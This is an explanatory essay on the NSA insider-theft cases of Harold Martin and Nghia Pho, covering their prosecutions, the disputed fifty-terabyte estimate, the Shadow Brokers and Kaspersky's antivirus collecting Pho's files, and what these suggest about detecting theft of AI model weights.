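# The undetected removal of NSA secrets by Harold Martin and Nghia Pho, and what it implies for detecting theft of AI model weights

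## The two cases and the question they raise

Harold T. Martin III and Nghia Hoang Pho both worked for the US National Security Agency (NSA), Martin as a contractor and Pho as an employee, and both took classified material home for years. Federal prosecutors in Maryland charged them separately, and each pleaded guilty to one count of keeping national defense information without authority. Pho received a 66-month prison sentence in 2018, and Martin received nine years in 2019. Their cases raise the question of whether a company that builds advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems would notice if someone copied the files that make those systems work.

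The NSA is part of the Department of Defense and is based at Fort Meade, Maryland. According to the facts Pho signed in his plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice (2017), the agency intercepts foreign communications to produce intelligence for policymakers and the armed forces, and it protects the government's classified computer systems. The intercepted material is called signals intelligence. Pho worked in Tailored Access Operations (TAO), the unit that broke into foreign computers and built the tools for doing so. Such tools lose much of their value once a target learns how they work, so the agency guards its methods at least as closely as the information it collects with them. In a letter to Pho's judge, Admiral Michael Rogers, then the agency's director, wrote that the compromise of a single collection technique can put many sources of intelligence at risk (NSA, 2018).

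Many of the people who work inside agencies like the NSA are contractors, not government employees. A cleared contractor works for a private company but holds a security clearance, which the government grants after vetting, and works in the agency's buildings and on its computers. The distinction matters little for theft, because contractors and employees are both insiders, people with legitimate access to the material they take.

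### Classification and clearances

The US government classifies secrets by how much harm their release could do. Under the presidential order in force when Martin and Pho came to court, an official could mark information Confidential if its unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be "exceptionally grave". The official also had to be able to identify and describe the damage.

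Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) is a further restriction that can apply at any of these levels. The government divides its most sensitive material into compartments, and a person needs both a clearance and separate approval to read what is in each one. A Top Secret clearance therefore does not give access to every Top Secret file. The holder must also have signed a non-disclosure agreement and must need the specific information for their job (the "need to know" requirement).

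Other rules require classified papers to show their classification level in the header and footer and a marking on every paragraph. Staff may store these papers only in approved facilities and containers. Martin and Pho both held clearances up to Top Secret/SCI and had years of training in these rules, so neither could plausibly have been unaware that the material he removed was classified. Martin's training materials specifically warned him against keeping classified information at home or in his car.

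### The two men

Martin, of Glen Burnie, Maryland, served in the US Navy from 1988 to 1992. Between December 1993 and August 2016 he worked for at least seven private companies on assignments at parts of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. In the plea agreement that the U.S. Department of Justice (2019) filed, he admitted that from the late 1990s he stole classified documents, on paper and in digital form, and kept them in his house, on the land around it and in his car. When investigators searched the property on 27 August 2016, he first denied this, then admitted it when they confronted him with particular documents. They recovered more than 50 terabytes of material, according to CyberScoop's *NSA contractor pleads guilty to charge of hoarding troves of classified docs*, and prosecutors based the charges on twenty documents. Thirteen of those concern the NSA and five come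 from US Cyber Command, the military's command for computer warfare. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs spy satellites, and the Central Intelligence Agency account for one each. The dated ones range from August 1996 to 17 August 2016, ten days before the search.

Martin pleaded guilty to one count, which concerned a March 2014 briefing for the NSA's leadership. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *Judgment in a Criminal Case* (2019) records the nine-year sentence that both sides had agreed on, with credit from the day of the search. The court dismissed the other nineteen counts. The maximum sentence for a single count is ten years.

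Pho joined TAO as a developer in April 2006. He admitted that from about 2010 until March 2015 he took documents home, many of them marked Top Secret and SCI, and kept them on paper and in digital form in several places in his house. At his sentencing he said he had taken copies so that he could work from home, and that he was trying to earn a promotion as he neared retirement (AP, *Md. ex-NSA worker sentenced for taking secret documents home*, 2018). Prosecutors had agreed to recommend eight years in prison, and the judge gave him five and a half. SecurityWeek linked the case to the US government's ban on antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky.

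Both plea agreements raise the offence level because the defendant abused a position of trust, or used a special skill, in a way that made the crime easier to commit or conceal. Each man carried out the theft using access he needed for his job.

### Keeping secrets and passing them on

The crime in both cases falls under section 793(e) of title 18 of the US Code, part of the Espionage Act, a 1917 law best known for its use against spies. The section forbids anyone with unauthorised possession of national defense information from communicating it to a person not entitled to receive it, or from willfully retaining it and failing to hand it over to an official who is entitled to it. David Aaron, one of the prosecutors in Martin's case, notes in an article for Georgetown Law that both acts carry the same penalty. Delivering such information to a foreign government is a separate crime under section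 794.

Prosecutors charged Martin and Pho only with retention, not disclosure. The German broadcaster DW reported that Martin's judge acknowledged at sentencing that there was no evidence Martin had meant to pass anything on. That does not establish that nobody else obtained the material. Prosecutors do not have to settle that question in a retention case, and the two guilty pleas leave it open.

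An insider with a Top Secret clearance who is allowed to read a document at his desk is in unauthorised possession of it once he carries it out of the building without permission. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Brief in Response to Order Dated February 16 2018* (2018), prosecutors in Martin's case explained that possession is unauthorised if the person has no clearance, has a clearance but no need to know, or has both but took the information from official premises without permission.

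"National defense information" is also a different category from "classified information", a phrase that does not appear in section 793(e). Courts have taken national defense information to mean information that relates to the country's defence and that the government holds closely. The federal appeals court that covers Maryland adds that disclosing it must be potentially damaging to the United States or useful to an enemy. Classification is strong evidence on these points, but a jury decides them.

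The hardest legal dispute in Martin's case was over what the government had to prove he knew. The judge asked both sides to suppose that Martin knew he had a pile of documents, and that Document A was in it. Did the government have to prove he knew that Document A was there, and knew what it contained? In its brief, the government said it had to prove neither. It read "willfully" to mean that the defendant knew in general that his conduct was unlawful and did not act by mistake or carelessness. The prosecutors compared Martin to a trained worker who takes home a box marked "TOP SECRET" without ever looking inside. They argued that any stricter test would let a thief escape conviction by stealing so much that he lost track of it.

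Martin's lawyers replied that if the government did not have to prove he knew the charged document was in the pile, it would no longer have to show that he knowingly possessed it. Judge Marvin Garbis sided with the prosecutors, as Code and Dagger reported in *Ex-NSA Contractor Stole Docs From 4 Government Agencies, Prosecutors Say*. Aaron later described a slightly stricter standard than the brief did, under which the defendant must know both that he possesses national defense information and that the nature of the information makes his possession illegal. Under either standard, the government could convict Martin without showing that he, or anyone else, knew exactly what he had taken. His plea agreement lists twenty documents and is not a full inventory of what he took.

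### What model weights are

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots consists of a very large set of numbers and instructions for doing arithmetic with them. The program converts input text to numbers, combines those with the model's numbers through multiplication and addition, and uses the result to determine the output text. Before training, the model's numbers are close to random and the output is gibberish. Training adjusts them little by little, using an enormous amount of text, until the output becomes useful. The resulting numbers are the model weights, which engineers store as ordinary computer files.

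A thief who copies those files needs little else to run the model: a comparatively short program to do the arithmetic, a small file describing how the numbers fit together, and enough suitable chips. Developers have published several good programs, and anyone with money can rent the chips. He does not need the training data, the months of computing or the researchers it took to find the numbers, but he also would not learn from the copy how to build the next model. Running it for his own use would be enough for many of the purposes that worry governments, though serving it to millions of customers would take far more hardware.

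Copying also leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing. After someone copies a set of weights, the company's model keeps answering customers as before. Evidence of the theft has to come from a log showing that an account read the files, a record of data crossing the network or going onto a portable drive, or the later appearance of the model in someone else's hands. The same is true of digital documents, and Pho, by his own account, took copies.

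The NSA and an AI company differ more in what they can do after discovering a theft. Rogers told the court that Pho's conduct had left the NSA with no choice but to abandon certain initiatives, at great cost. Abandoning them limited what an adversary could gain from knowing about them. An AI company can withdraw a stolen model from sale, but the thief's copy will work as well as before. Early detection therefore matters more to the company, because it has little chance of getting the weights back before they spread unless it catches the theft in progress or very soon afterwards.

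### The question, and four words for it

The prosecutors' brief says Martin worked in guarded facilities, closed to anyone without a clearance, where protecting classified information was a "pervasive and paramount concern". He still took material out of them for nearly two decades, and Pho took material from the NSA for about five years. AI companies are younger, have commercial reasons to move fast, and do not secure their offices as tightly as the NSA does. If a leading intelligence agency missed bulk removal for years, would an AI company notice a few terabytes leaving? Concluding that it would not means assuming that the agency really did miss what was happening, that carrying documents home resembles copying weights out of a data centre, and that the means of detection are similar in the two places.

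Answering this question requires careful wording, because press accounts of both cases often conflate four things that can happen separately. A hospital clerk and a patient's file can serve as an example.

- Removal is taking material out of the place or system where it is authorised to be, as when the clerk slips the file into her bag and goes home.
- Retention is keeping the material without authority, as when she puts the file in a drawer and does not bring it back.
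- Exposure is a state in which an outsider could have obtained the material, whether or not anyone is shown to have done so, as when she leaves the file overnight on the seat of an unlocked car.
- Disclosure is passing the material to someone not entitled to it, as when she hands the file to a reporter.

Martin and Pho both admitted removing and keeping NSA secrets. In his letter, Rogers argued that Pho had exposed a "tremendous volume" of collection tools by leaving them unprotected, in digital form, on devices connected to the internet. He did not claim that Pho gave anything to anyone. Officials use the word "compromised" freely in such cases, but it does not establish whether an outsider had the material. Rogers wrote that once the government loses control of classified material, it must often treat it as compromised because it can no longer be certain that the material is still secret.

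With model weights, the four events can happen years apart or almost at once. An employee who copies the files to a drive and keeps it in a desk at home has removed and retained them, but months might pass before anyone else has a chance to obtain them. A hacker who copies them over the internet is already an outsider, so the weights are in the wrong hands as soon as the transfer finishes. That theft would leave no long interval like those in the Martin and Pho cases, when the government could in principle still have recovered everything.

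## Harold Martin and the fifty terabytes

Martin's thefts went undiscovered for most of his working life. The Navy gave him a Secret clearance while he was on active duty and raised it to Top Secret in August 1994, when he was a reservist and had already started contract work. The U.S. government's *Government's Response to Defendant's Motion for a Detention Hearing* (2016), which asked the court to keep him in jail before trial, dated his access to Top Secret information from 1996. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2017) alleged that he began stealing no earlier than that year, and in his plea he admitted stealing from the late 1990s. The exact start remains unclear. The oldest dated document in the charges is an NSA weekly summary from August 1996, but he could have taken it at any time after it was written.

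Martin's last employer, of at least seven, was Booz Allen Hamilton, the consulting firm that had also employed Edward Snowden, who leaked a large collection of NSA documents to journalists in 2013. Martin worked at the NSA from 2012 to 2015, according to CyberScoop's *Former NSA contractor sentenced to 9 years for theft of government info*, and he once worked for TAO, according to Nextgov's *Ex-NSA Contractor to Serve 9 Years for Hoarding Classified Information* (2019). When the FBI arrested him, he was studying for a doctorate in information security management, the general subject of his contract work.

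Fifteen of the twenty documents in the indictment have dates. One is from 1996, one from 2002, six from 2007 to 2009, three from 2014 and four from 2016. The 2016 documents all concern Cyber Command, which fits CyberScoop's dates for Martin's time at the NSA. He must have removed the latest, dated 17 August, during the ten days before the search, after sending the messages that led the FBI to his house.

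### The messages and the search

On 13 August 2016, someone using the Twitter account @HAL_999999999 asked a researcher at Kaspersky to arrange a conversation with the company's chief executive, Eugene Kaspersky. Security Affairs' *Former NSA contractor sentenced to 9 years for stealing classified data* gives that date, and SiliconANGLE's *Kaspersky employees helped the NSA catch a data-stealing contractor* (2019) reports five messages to two researchers in total. The sender added "shelf life, three weeks". Soon afterwards, an anonymous group calling itself the Shadow Brokers advertised stolen NSA hacking tools online. Nextgov put the gap at less than an hour, while investigators put it at hours, according to Abdollah and Tucker's Associated Press report, *Mystery of NSA leak lingers as stolen document case winds up* (2019).

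Kaspersky turned Martin in to the NSA, according to two anonymous sources cited by Zetter (2019) in Politico. The company's researchers supplied screenshots of the messages along with Martin's name and location, according to Tom's Guide's *Kaspersky Helped NSA Catch Spyware Leaker (Report)*. Later accounts like this one draw on Zetter's reporting, so they do not confirm it independently. Kaspersky declined to discuss the case with the Associated Press.

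A court ruling supports part of the story. In December 2018 Judge Richard Bennett described the "shelf life" message and the request for a meeting, but the recipient's name is blacked out in the public version of his opinion. According to the opinion, the FBI was investigating the online disclosure of stolen government property when it applied for warrants. Agents argued that Martin would have had access to the same classified information that had appeared online. The warrant was dated 25 August, according to emptywheel's *Hal Martin Manages to Obtain a Better Legal Outcome than Reality Winner* (2018), a post on a national security blog. The search took place two days later, two weeks after the first message.

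About twenty officers went to the house in Glen Burnie with a battering ram and a stun grenade, and state troopers closed the road. The warrants covered the house, two storage sheds, Martin's car and Martin himself, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Maryland Man Charged With Removal of Classified Materials*. One of the sheds was dusty and unlocked. Agents seized six full bankers' boxes of paper and dozens of computers and storage devices, including external hard drives, optical discs and USB drives. Many of the marked documents lay in the open in his home office, or on the back seat and in the boot of his car.

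Prosecutors singled out two of the papers in their detention memo. The first, found in the car, was a printed email chain marked Top Secret, with handwritten notes on the back. The notes described the NSA's classified computer infrastructure and explained even basic concepts, as though for a reader outside the intelligence agencies. The second was a plan for operations against an enemy of the United States, and its heading restricted it to people with an absolute need to know. Martin had no part in that operation. Agents also found personal information about government employees and, according to Pulse Uganda's *NSA Contractor Who Hoarded Secrets at Home Is Sentenced to Nine Years*, a reprint of a New York Times report, software from his job at TAO.

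Martin left all this material exposed. He had no enclosed garage and routinely parked in the driveway, so a car thief could have driven off with Top Secret papers. Some government property was also in his online accounts. In the plea agreement, the U.S. Department of Justice promised not to bring further charges over property found in his "electronic communications accounts", but did not specify whether any of it was classified.

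Agents questioned Martin for four hours during the search. Prosecutors called the interview "non-custodial", which would have meant that agents did not have to warn him of his right to silence. Martin's lawyers later asked the court to exclude his statements, the physical evidence and his phone's location records. Judge Bennett's *Memorandum Opinion* for the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland excluded the statements but let prosecutors use the rest. A jury would therefore not have heard Martin's first denials or later admissions as part of the prosecution's case, but they are public because he signed an account of them in his plea agreement.

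### Twenty counts and one briefing

Prosecutors charged Martin on 29 August 2016 in a complaint that stayed sealed until October. They accused him of stealing government property and of removing classified material without authority, and cited six Top Secret documents that an agency had produced in 2014. The removal charge carried at most a year in prison. On 8 February 2017 a grand jury returned a far more serious indictment, with twenty counts of willful retention, one per document.

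Those twenty were a small selection from what agents had seized. Ellingsen's *Harold Thomas Martin III's Indictment and Arraignment* (2017) explains that the government had asked for more time before the indictment because it was still working through multiple terabytes of data. The selection also includes no hacking tools. emptywheel's *US Indicts Hal Martin but Offers No Hint He's the Source* (2017) suggests that prosecutors probably left them out to avoid confirming that the NSA had such tools. The charges therefore show little about what the whole collection contained, and even less about its size.

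Martin pleaded not guilty on 14 February 2017. The Washington Times (2018) reported that he was due to plead guilty to a single count in January 2018, under an arrangement that would have left the other nineteen open. That plea did not go ahead, and by February 2018 the two sides were arguing over what the government had to prove he knew.

Martin pleaded guilty on 28 March 2019 to the count over the March 2014 briefing. The briefing set out plans for one of the agency's organisations, and he had multiple copies of it, according to iNFOnews' *Ex-NSA contractor pleads guilty in theft of secret documents*. Prosecutors dropped the other counts and agreed to bring no more charges over the government property that agents had seized from him, his house and his car. Martin accepted that they could have proved he kept all twenty documents, along with "a vast quantity" of other marked material he stole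 from his workplaces.

### What the fifty terabytes measured

Martin pleaded guilty to keeping one document. He did not admit to taking fifty terabytes of secrets, though accounts of the case commonly say he did, and neither the indictment nor the statement of facts he signed contains any figure for the volume of data. Dark Reading's *Ex-NSA Contractor Gets 9 Years for Retaining Defense Data*, for example, goes straight from what he admitted to "at least 50 terabytes of stolen files and classified data".

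The fifty-terabyte figure comes from the detention memo, which prosecutors filed on 20 October 2016, less than eight weeks after the search. They wrote that agents had seized devices "containing, conservatively, fifty terabytes of information". The authorities still had to review this information to determine its source, its classification level and how much of it was national defense information, though prosecutors expected much of it to be. The figure was therefore an estimate of everything on the devices, made before anyone had established how much of it belonged to the government.

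The dozens of computers and drives in Martin's house would have held much besides stolen secrets, including operating systems, ordinary programs, personal files, his doctoral research and multiple copies of all of these. Prosecutors reported that he used virtual machines extensively. These are simulated computers stored as files that can each take up tens of gigabytes. The memo does not explain how investigators reached the fifty-terabyte estimate, or whether they counted the size of the files or the capacity of the drives.

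Journalists dropped the qualification almost at once. On the day of the filing, *Government alleges huge theft by NSA contractor* (Nakashima, 2016) reported prosecutors as saying that Martin "took at least 50 terabytes of data". When the indictment appeared, The Washington Times (2017) reported that Martin was accused of stealing "more than a half-billion pages of top-secret documents". The grand jury had not alleged this. A footnote in the memo equated one gigabyte with about 10,000 pages of text and images, which makes 50 terabytes about half a billion pages. The newspaper's figure matches that total if everything on every device is counted as Top Secret documents.

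Before the sentencing, Robert Hur, then the US Attorney for Maryland, told the Associated Press that the government's first estimate had been revised significantly downward. Tucker and Kunzelman (2019) reported this in *Ex-NSA contractor sentenced to 9 years for stolen documents*, but gave no new figure and cited no document. WJCT's *Ex-NSA Contractor Who Stole Top Secret Documents Is Sentenced To 9 Years*, a local station's copy of a report by the US broadcaster NPR, says the amount was "later estimated to be far lower", without giving a source. The most likely source is Hur. NPR's report cites the Associated Press for Martin's apology, so its writers had probably seen that story.

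The lower estimate cannot be traced further to a filing or hearing. Hur's statement in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison*, issued on the same day, refers only to a "vast quantity" of information. Tracing the estimate is difficult partly because the court did not release the sentencing filings through PACER, the public database of federal court records, as emptywheel's *Hal Martin Sentencing Leaves All Questions Unanswered* (2019) notes. CyberScoop obtained both sides' sentencing memoranda, but its article repeats "up to 50 terabytes" and does not mention a revision. A document that the public has not seen may contain a corrected figure.

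Hur's remark still deserves weight. In the same interview he complained that the defence was minimising the crime, so he had little reason to lower the number unless the evidence required it. It is unclear, however, whether investigators lowered their estimate of all the data on the devices or only of the government's share. The amount of stolen data remains unknown, and fifty terabytes is best treated as a ceiling.

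### Ten gigabytes a day

Suppose that the full fifty terabytes, which is an upper limit, came from Martin's workplaces and that he took the same amount every working day. Over twenty years of 250 working days each, that is 10 gigabytes a day, or 100,000 pages at the memo's rate of 10,000 pages to the gigabyte. To choose the pages individually, he would have had to judge more than three every second of an eight-hour day while also doing his job.

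The government has not published its lower figure, so the table below repeats the calculation for smaller totals. The second and third rows are illustrations, not official estimates.

| Total taken from work | Average per working day | Total pages | Pages per working day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 terabytes | 10 gigabytes | 500 million | 100,000 |
| 5 terabytes | 1 gigabyte | 50 million | 10,000 |
| 500 gigabytes | 0.1 gigabytes | 5 million | 1,000 |

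Even if the page count were a hundredth of the original estimate, Martin would have had to choose about two pages a minute, all day, for twenty years. He cannot have built a collection near this size by selecting documents one at a time. If much of the data came from the government, he must have copied whole folders or drives, or taken files such as software, for which a page count means little. If he selected each file, most of the fifty terabytes was not government material.

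By contrast, Martin could easily have chosen the paper documents by hand. A bankers' box holds roughly 2,500 sheets, so six full boxes come to about 15,000, or three sheets per working day. The email chain in the car, with his own notes on the back, looks like something he picked out.

The daily average is much less informative about how the data left. In 1996, 10 gigabytes would have filled about fifteen compact discs. By 2016 a single thumb drive could hold several times as much, so Martin probably took far more in the later years than in the earlier ones. Copying a terabyte on 50 occasions would give the same total as copying 10 gigabytes on 5,000 days, but it would look entirely different to anyone monitoring the computers. The average therefore doesn't show that the NSA failed to notice 10 gigabytes leaving every day. Martin also stole from several agencies, and no single one could have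 seen the full extent of the theft.

### The Shadow Brokers

When agents went to Martin's home in Glen Burnie, they were looking for the source of the NSA hacking tools that the Shadow Brokers had just begun offering for sale. The group released the tools in bulk in April 2017. The US government believes that North Korea and Russia used them in cyberattacks around the world. The security expert Bruce Schneier told Abdollah and Tucker that the leak had probably done more damage than Snowden's.

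Investigators had reasonable grounds for suspecting Martin of feeding information to the Shadow Brokers. He had access to similar material, kept TAO software at home, and had approached a Russian company just before the group's first release. According to Nextgov, the government believed at the time of his arrest that he was the group's source. Prosecutors never charged him with the leak and have not publicly linked him to the group.

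The group went on posting while Martin was in custody, beginning with a release on 28 August, the day after the search. People who doubt the connection usually cite this, and it is good evidence that somebody else ran the account, but it does not establish where that person got the tools. A hacker could have copied them from one of Martin's machines without his knowledge, though there is no public evidence that this happened.

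The security company Symantec found that Buckeye, a hacking group with ties to the Chinese government, was already using the tools at least a year before the April 2017 release, according to CyberScoop's report on the sentencing. That would be about four months before Martin's messages to Kaspersky, so at least one outside group had the tools before he could have offered them to anyone through those messages. The finding does not establish how the Shadow Brokers got the tools.

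The messages remain unexplained. The blogger at emptywheel had earlier suggested that a hacker could easily have taken over Martin's Twitter account and sent them. At the sentencing, his lawyer James Wyda said there was no indication that Martin had intended any transaction, which seems to concede that Martin wrote the messages. When Bennett reminded the prosecutors of the timing, one of them, Zachary Myers, would say only that the timeline was in the facts of the case. The New York Times reported that Martin soon broke off contact with Kaspersky and never delivered anything. Hur said there was no evidence that Martin ever transmitted classified information to anyone, according to the Associated Press (2019).

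### Theft or hoarding

The prosecutors' account of Martin's motive changed during the case. In October 2016 they presented him as someone who might flee or sell what he knew. They cited his ten firearms, his online conversations in Russian, his encryption and anonymity software, and a video he had watched that July about how the authorities catch people trying to stay anonymous online. They also quoted a letter, apparently from 2007, in which he called his co-workers "clowns", criticised their computer security and threatened to expose them if they damaged his future.

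Prosecutors made these arguments to have Martin denied bail, long before investigators had finished going through the devices. Some were weak. Nextgov noted that a computer security specialist's use of anonymity tools would probably not attract attention in any other context. The notes on the back of the email chain are harder to explain away, since Martin had no obvious reason to define basic terms for himself. However, prosecutors never identified anyone he might have written them for.

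By 2019 the government's case was simpler. "This is not a case of hoarding, this is stealing," Myers told the court. He said Martin knew his conduct was wrong, illegal and dangerous, had collected only government documents, and kept them in a logical order.

At the 2016 detention hearing, Martin's lawyer, Wyda, said that Martin had begun taking material home to be better at his job, and that the habit had grown beyond his control. The defence's sentencing memorandum called it a hoarding disorder. Wyda told the court that his client had an autism spectrum disorder that had long gone undiagnosed, and that the documents had become part of his identity. His lawyers had also said that he took home more than he could ever absorb, which fits the amount he took better than the idea of a spy filling orders. His wife told CBS that he had recognised his illness before the arrest, but had feared that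 seeking treatment would cost him his clearance and his job.

Bennett doubted the hoarding explanation because Martin seemed to him too well organised for a hoarder. According to the emptywheel post, this was hard to reconcile with the chaos people described at the time of the arrest. In 2016 prosecutors had also written of documents "left lying about in his vehicle and home". Both descriptions could be accurate if Martin kept well-organised files in a messy house.

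Judge Bennett did not have to choose between the two accounts, because the parties had already agreed on the sentence and willful retention requires no particular motive. A compulsive collector who knows he is breaking the rules is as guilty of it as a calculating thief. In his judgment at the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, Bennett recommended psychological counselling and mental health treatment in prison, and he made a treatment programme a condition of Martin's supervised release.

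## Nghia Pho, his home computer and Kaspersky

Nobody has shown that an outsider reached the papers in Harold Martin's car and shed. Nghia Pho put NSA files on a home computer connected to the internet, and US officials believe Russian intelligence obtained them from it.

Pho, a naturalized US citizen from Vietnam, lived in Ellicott City, near Baltimore. He joined TAO in 2006 and took material home from 2010, when he was about 60, until March 2015. The Department of Justice's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Over 5 Years in Federal Prison* refers to "massive troves" of material without giving a quantity.

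The government kept the case secret until 1 December 2017, the day Pho pleaded guilty. A courtroom official called the charges "super-sealed", according to Equipo Nizkor's *Former N.S.A. Employee Pleads Guilty to Taking Classified Information*, a reprint of a New York Times report. One part of the plea agreement was still under seal when Judge George Russell sentenced him in September 2018.

The advisory sentencing guidelines suggested 78 to 97 months, according to the blog ipview (2018). Prosecutors asked for 96 months, and Pho's lawyer, Robert Bonsib, asked for home detention. Judge Russell sentenced Pho to 66 months, a year below the range, followed by three years of supervised release. He called Pho's conduct "extraordinarily serious", but was plainly bothered by the treatment of David Petraeus. Petraeus, a former CIA director, had kept highly classified information at home, shared it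 with his girlfriend and lied to investigators, and he received probation. "Did he do one day in prison?" the judge asked, according to a Politico report quoted in emptywheel's *The Two Legitimacy Problems with the Nghia Pho Sentence* (2018).

### Why he took the files

In a letter to the judge, Pho wrote that he had needed extra time to "cut and paste" from his work into a good annual performance assessment. He wanted a promotion that would have raised his average salary over his best three years before he retired in 2019. He said this goal had blinded him to the agency's rules. In court, he denied sending anything to anyone or making any money from the material.

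Prosecutors answered that writing an annual review doesn't require five years of classified files, and that some of what agents found in Pho's house had nothing to do with his job.

Officials had given newspapers other explanations before his name became public, and emptywheel's *The Conflicting Homework Explanations in Three Kaspersky Stories* (2017) compared them. The Wall Street Journal's sources thought he might have wanted to work after hours. The Washington Post's said he was helping to write replacements for tools that Edward Snowden's leak had compromised. According to the New York Times, he wanted the material at hand while he updated his résumé. None of these explanations involves helping a foreign government, and he may well have had several reasons over the five years he took work home. The unrelated material suggests that he took more than any one of those tasks required.

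### What the NSA's director told the court

In a letter to Judge Russell dated 5 March 2018, Admiral Michael Rogers described harm beyond the initiatives that the NSA had to abandon. The agency had to account for everything Pho had exposed before it could assess the damage. Rogers called this work "tremendously expensive" and said it drew people away from gathering intelligence and developing new ways to gather it. He also wrote that the case had damaged trust among the agencies and foreign partners that share secrets with the NSA. He compared them to surgeons who must stop mid-operation to check whether an instrument is sterile.

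These are mostly consequences of the NSA's own response, which it would have faced whether or not anyone had copied the files. Rogers's letter does not mention Kaspersky or Russia. Rogers also had a personal stake in how people understood the breach. According to the Wall Street Journal, the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence had pressed President Obama to remove him, partly because of the number of breaches during his tenure.

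John Demers, the Justice Department's head of national security, said Pho's conduct had made some intelligence capabilities unusable. The Associated Press (2018) reported that Pho's lawyer, Bonsib, acknowledged "risk and potential damage" but said Pho had never hurt anyone or tried to pass the documents on. Both statements can be true, because a government can lose a capability by having to assume that an adversary knows about it.

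The Justice Department cited Rogers's letter again in 2022, in its dispute with Donald Trump over the classified records he had kept. According to emptywheel's *Trust* (2022), the department used the letter to support a footnote arguing that the government must assess how likely it is that someone accessed badly stored secrets.

### How an antivirus program collects a file

An antivirus program needs access to every file on a computer, because any of them might be malicious. It compares each file with signatures, which are descriptions of known malicious software, such as a distinctive string of code. The antivirus company's analysts write the signatures and send them to customers' machines in updates. When a file matches, the program can block it and send the company a copy to study.

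Some signatures are "silent", meaning the company learns of a match but the user sees no alert. Antivirus companies use them to check detections and reduce false alarms, as a Kaspersky spokeswoman explained in the Los Angeles Times' *Israel tipped off the NSA* (2017), a reprint of a Washington Post report.

In 2014 Kaspersky was studying the Equation Group, its name for the maker of a family of advanced hacking tools, widely believed to be part of the NSA. Kaspersky announced the discovery in February 2015, but its software was already searching customers' computers for the group's tools in 2014. If a developer of those tools ran Kaspersky on his home computer, the software could collect any work files he kept there.

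1. He plugs in a removable drive, and the antivirus program scans what is on it.
2. One file matches an Equation Group signature. The match is correct, because the file really is a hacking tool.
3. The program uploads that file to Kaspersky.
4. If the tool sits inside an archive, a single file that packs many others together, the program uploads the whole archive, including any documents the developer packed with it.
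5. An analyst opens the archive to find out what set off the signature.

The program never has to search for secrets. According to Kaspersky, this is how it came to hold classified American documents.

### What Kaspersky said it found

Kaspersky Lab published its findings in November 2017, six weeks after the first press reports, in its *Investigation Report for the September 2014 Equation malware detection incident*. The company said it had used analysts of non-Russian origin, working outside Russia, to avoid any suggestion of influence, but its findings rest on its own logs.

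The investigators searched for alerts that Equation Group signatures had produced from June 2014 onwards. In September 2014 alone, 43 signatures had produced more than two million hits, most of them from two signatures. They knew that some of their test signatures matched many harmless files, so they started with the signatures that had fired least often. They eventually came to one that had fired many times in a short period on a single computer, where it had matched an archive.

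Kaspersky dated the incident to between 11 September and 17 November 2014. Its software had detected 37 unique files and 218 objects on the computer, counting both programs and archives. The files' locations indicated that a developer of Equation Group tools had plugged in one or more removable drives. The archive held finished programs, what appeared to be their source code, and four Word documents bearing classification markings. Source code, the human-readable text programmers write to create a program, usually reveals far more about how a tool works than the finished program does.

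The analyst told the chief executive, Eugene Kaspersky, who ordered staff to delete the archive. The company kept the individual malicious programs that its signatures had matched. It said it deleted the archive because it needed only malware to protect its customers and was concerned about handling potentially classified material. It later required all its analysts to delete such material.

The report gives no date for the deletion. The journalist Kim Zetter asked when the new policy had begun, and the company did not answer, according to emptywheel's *Kaspersky's Carrot-and-Stick TAO Compromise Incident Report* (2017). The date matters because Israeli hackers were inside Kaspersky's network until the company discovered them in mid-2015, and they could have copied the archive if it was still there after they broke in.

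Kaspersky also found that someone else might have had access to the computer. At 23:38 local time on 4 October 2014, the user ran an installer from what the report describes as a pirated copy of Microsoft Office 2013. It contained a backdoor, a program that lets an outsider control a computer remotely. The company said he must have switched off its antivirus software to run the installer, though it could not tell when. Once the software was running again, it repeatedly blocked the backdoor's attempts to contact a web address that Kaspersky knew to be malicious.

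The backdoor was a commercial product, allegedly written by a Russian hacker in 2011 and sold on criminal forums. The servers controlling it were registered under a Chinese name. Neither detail identifies who used it, since anyone could buy the program and register a server under a false name.

The antivirus software raised 121 other alerts unrelated to the Equation Group over about two months. Some were for advertising software and banking malware, and others were for tools that extract passwords and code that exploits known flaws. Pho wrote hacking tools for a living and might have kept some of the password tools and exploit code on purpose, though press accounts have treated the alerts as evidence of a badly infected computer.

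The emptywheel post expressed disbelief that an NSA developer would turn off his antivirus program, install malware with a pirated copy of Office, and then turn the program back on. This is less odd than it sounds, because antivirus programs often flag the tools that unlock pirated software, and people turn off the antivirus for that reason. The story is also convenient for Kaspersky, since it explains how Russian hackers could have obtained the files without the company's involvement.

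### Russian hackers and an Israeli warning

The press reports that prompted Kaspersky's investigation described theft rather than an accidental upload. *Russian Hackers Stole NSA Data on U.S. Cyber Defense* (Lubold and Harris, 2017), published in the Wall Street Journal on 5 October, reported that hackers working for the Russian government had stolen NSA material from a contractor's home computer. The hackers appeared to have targeted him after identifying the files through his Kaspersky software. Reuters could not independently verify the report (Volz and Menn, 2017, *Russian hackers stole U.S. cyber secrets from NSA*).

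Five days later the New York Times reported Israel's role. According to the Anchorage Daily News' *How Israel caught Russian hackers scouring the world for U.S. secrets* (2017), a reprint of that report, Israeli intelligence broke into Kaspersky's network in 2014. There the Israelis watched Russian government hackers use the company's access to customers' computers to search for the code names of US intelligence programmes. Israel gave the NSA screenshots and other documentation.

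The Washington Post's version, reprinted in the Los Angeles Times, differs in saying that the Israelis saw NSA hacking tools on Kaspersky's network and alerted the agency, which then investigated and concluded that the Russian government had them.

The first half of the Post's account is compatible with Kaspersky's. The company admits that it kept the NSA programs its signatures had matched, so an intruder in its network could have found them there. The dispute is over whether the Russian government also obtained them. The evidence for that is statements by unnamed officials about classified material the public has not seen.

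Accounts differ on whether Kaspersky's software searched for classification markings. The Wall Street Journal reported that it looked for terms including "top secret", which the company denied. Rick Ledgett, a former deputy director of the NSA, claimed that it had searched for "TS/SCI", the marking for Top Secret compartmented material, according to emptywheel's *Shorter Kaspersky*. Kaspersky said it had checked its signatures and found none based on such markings.

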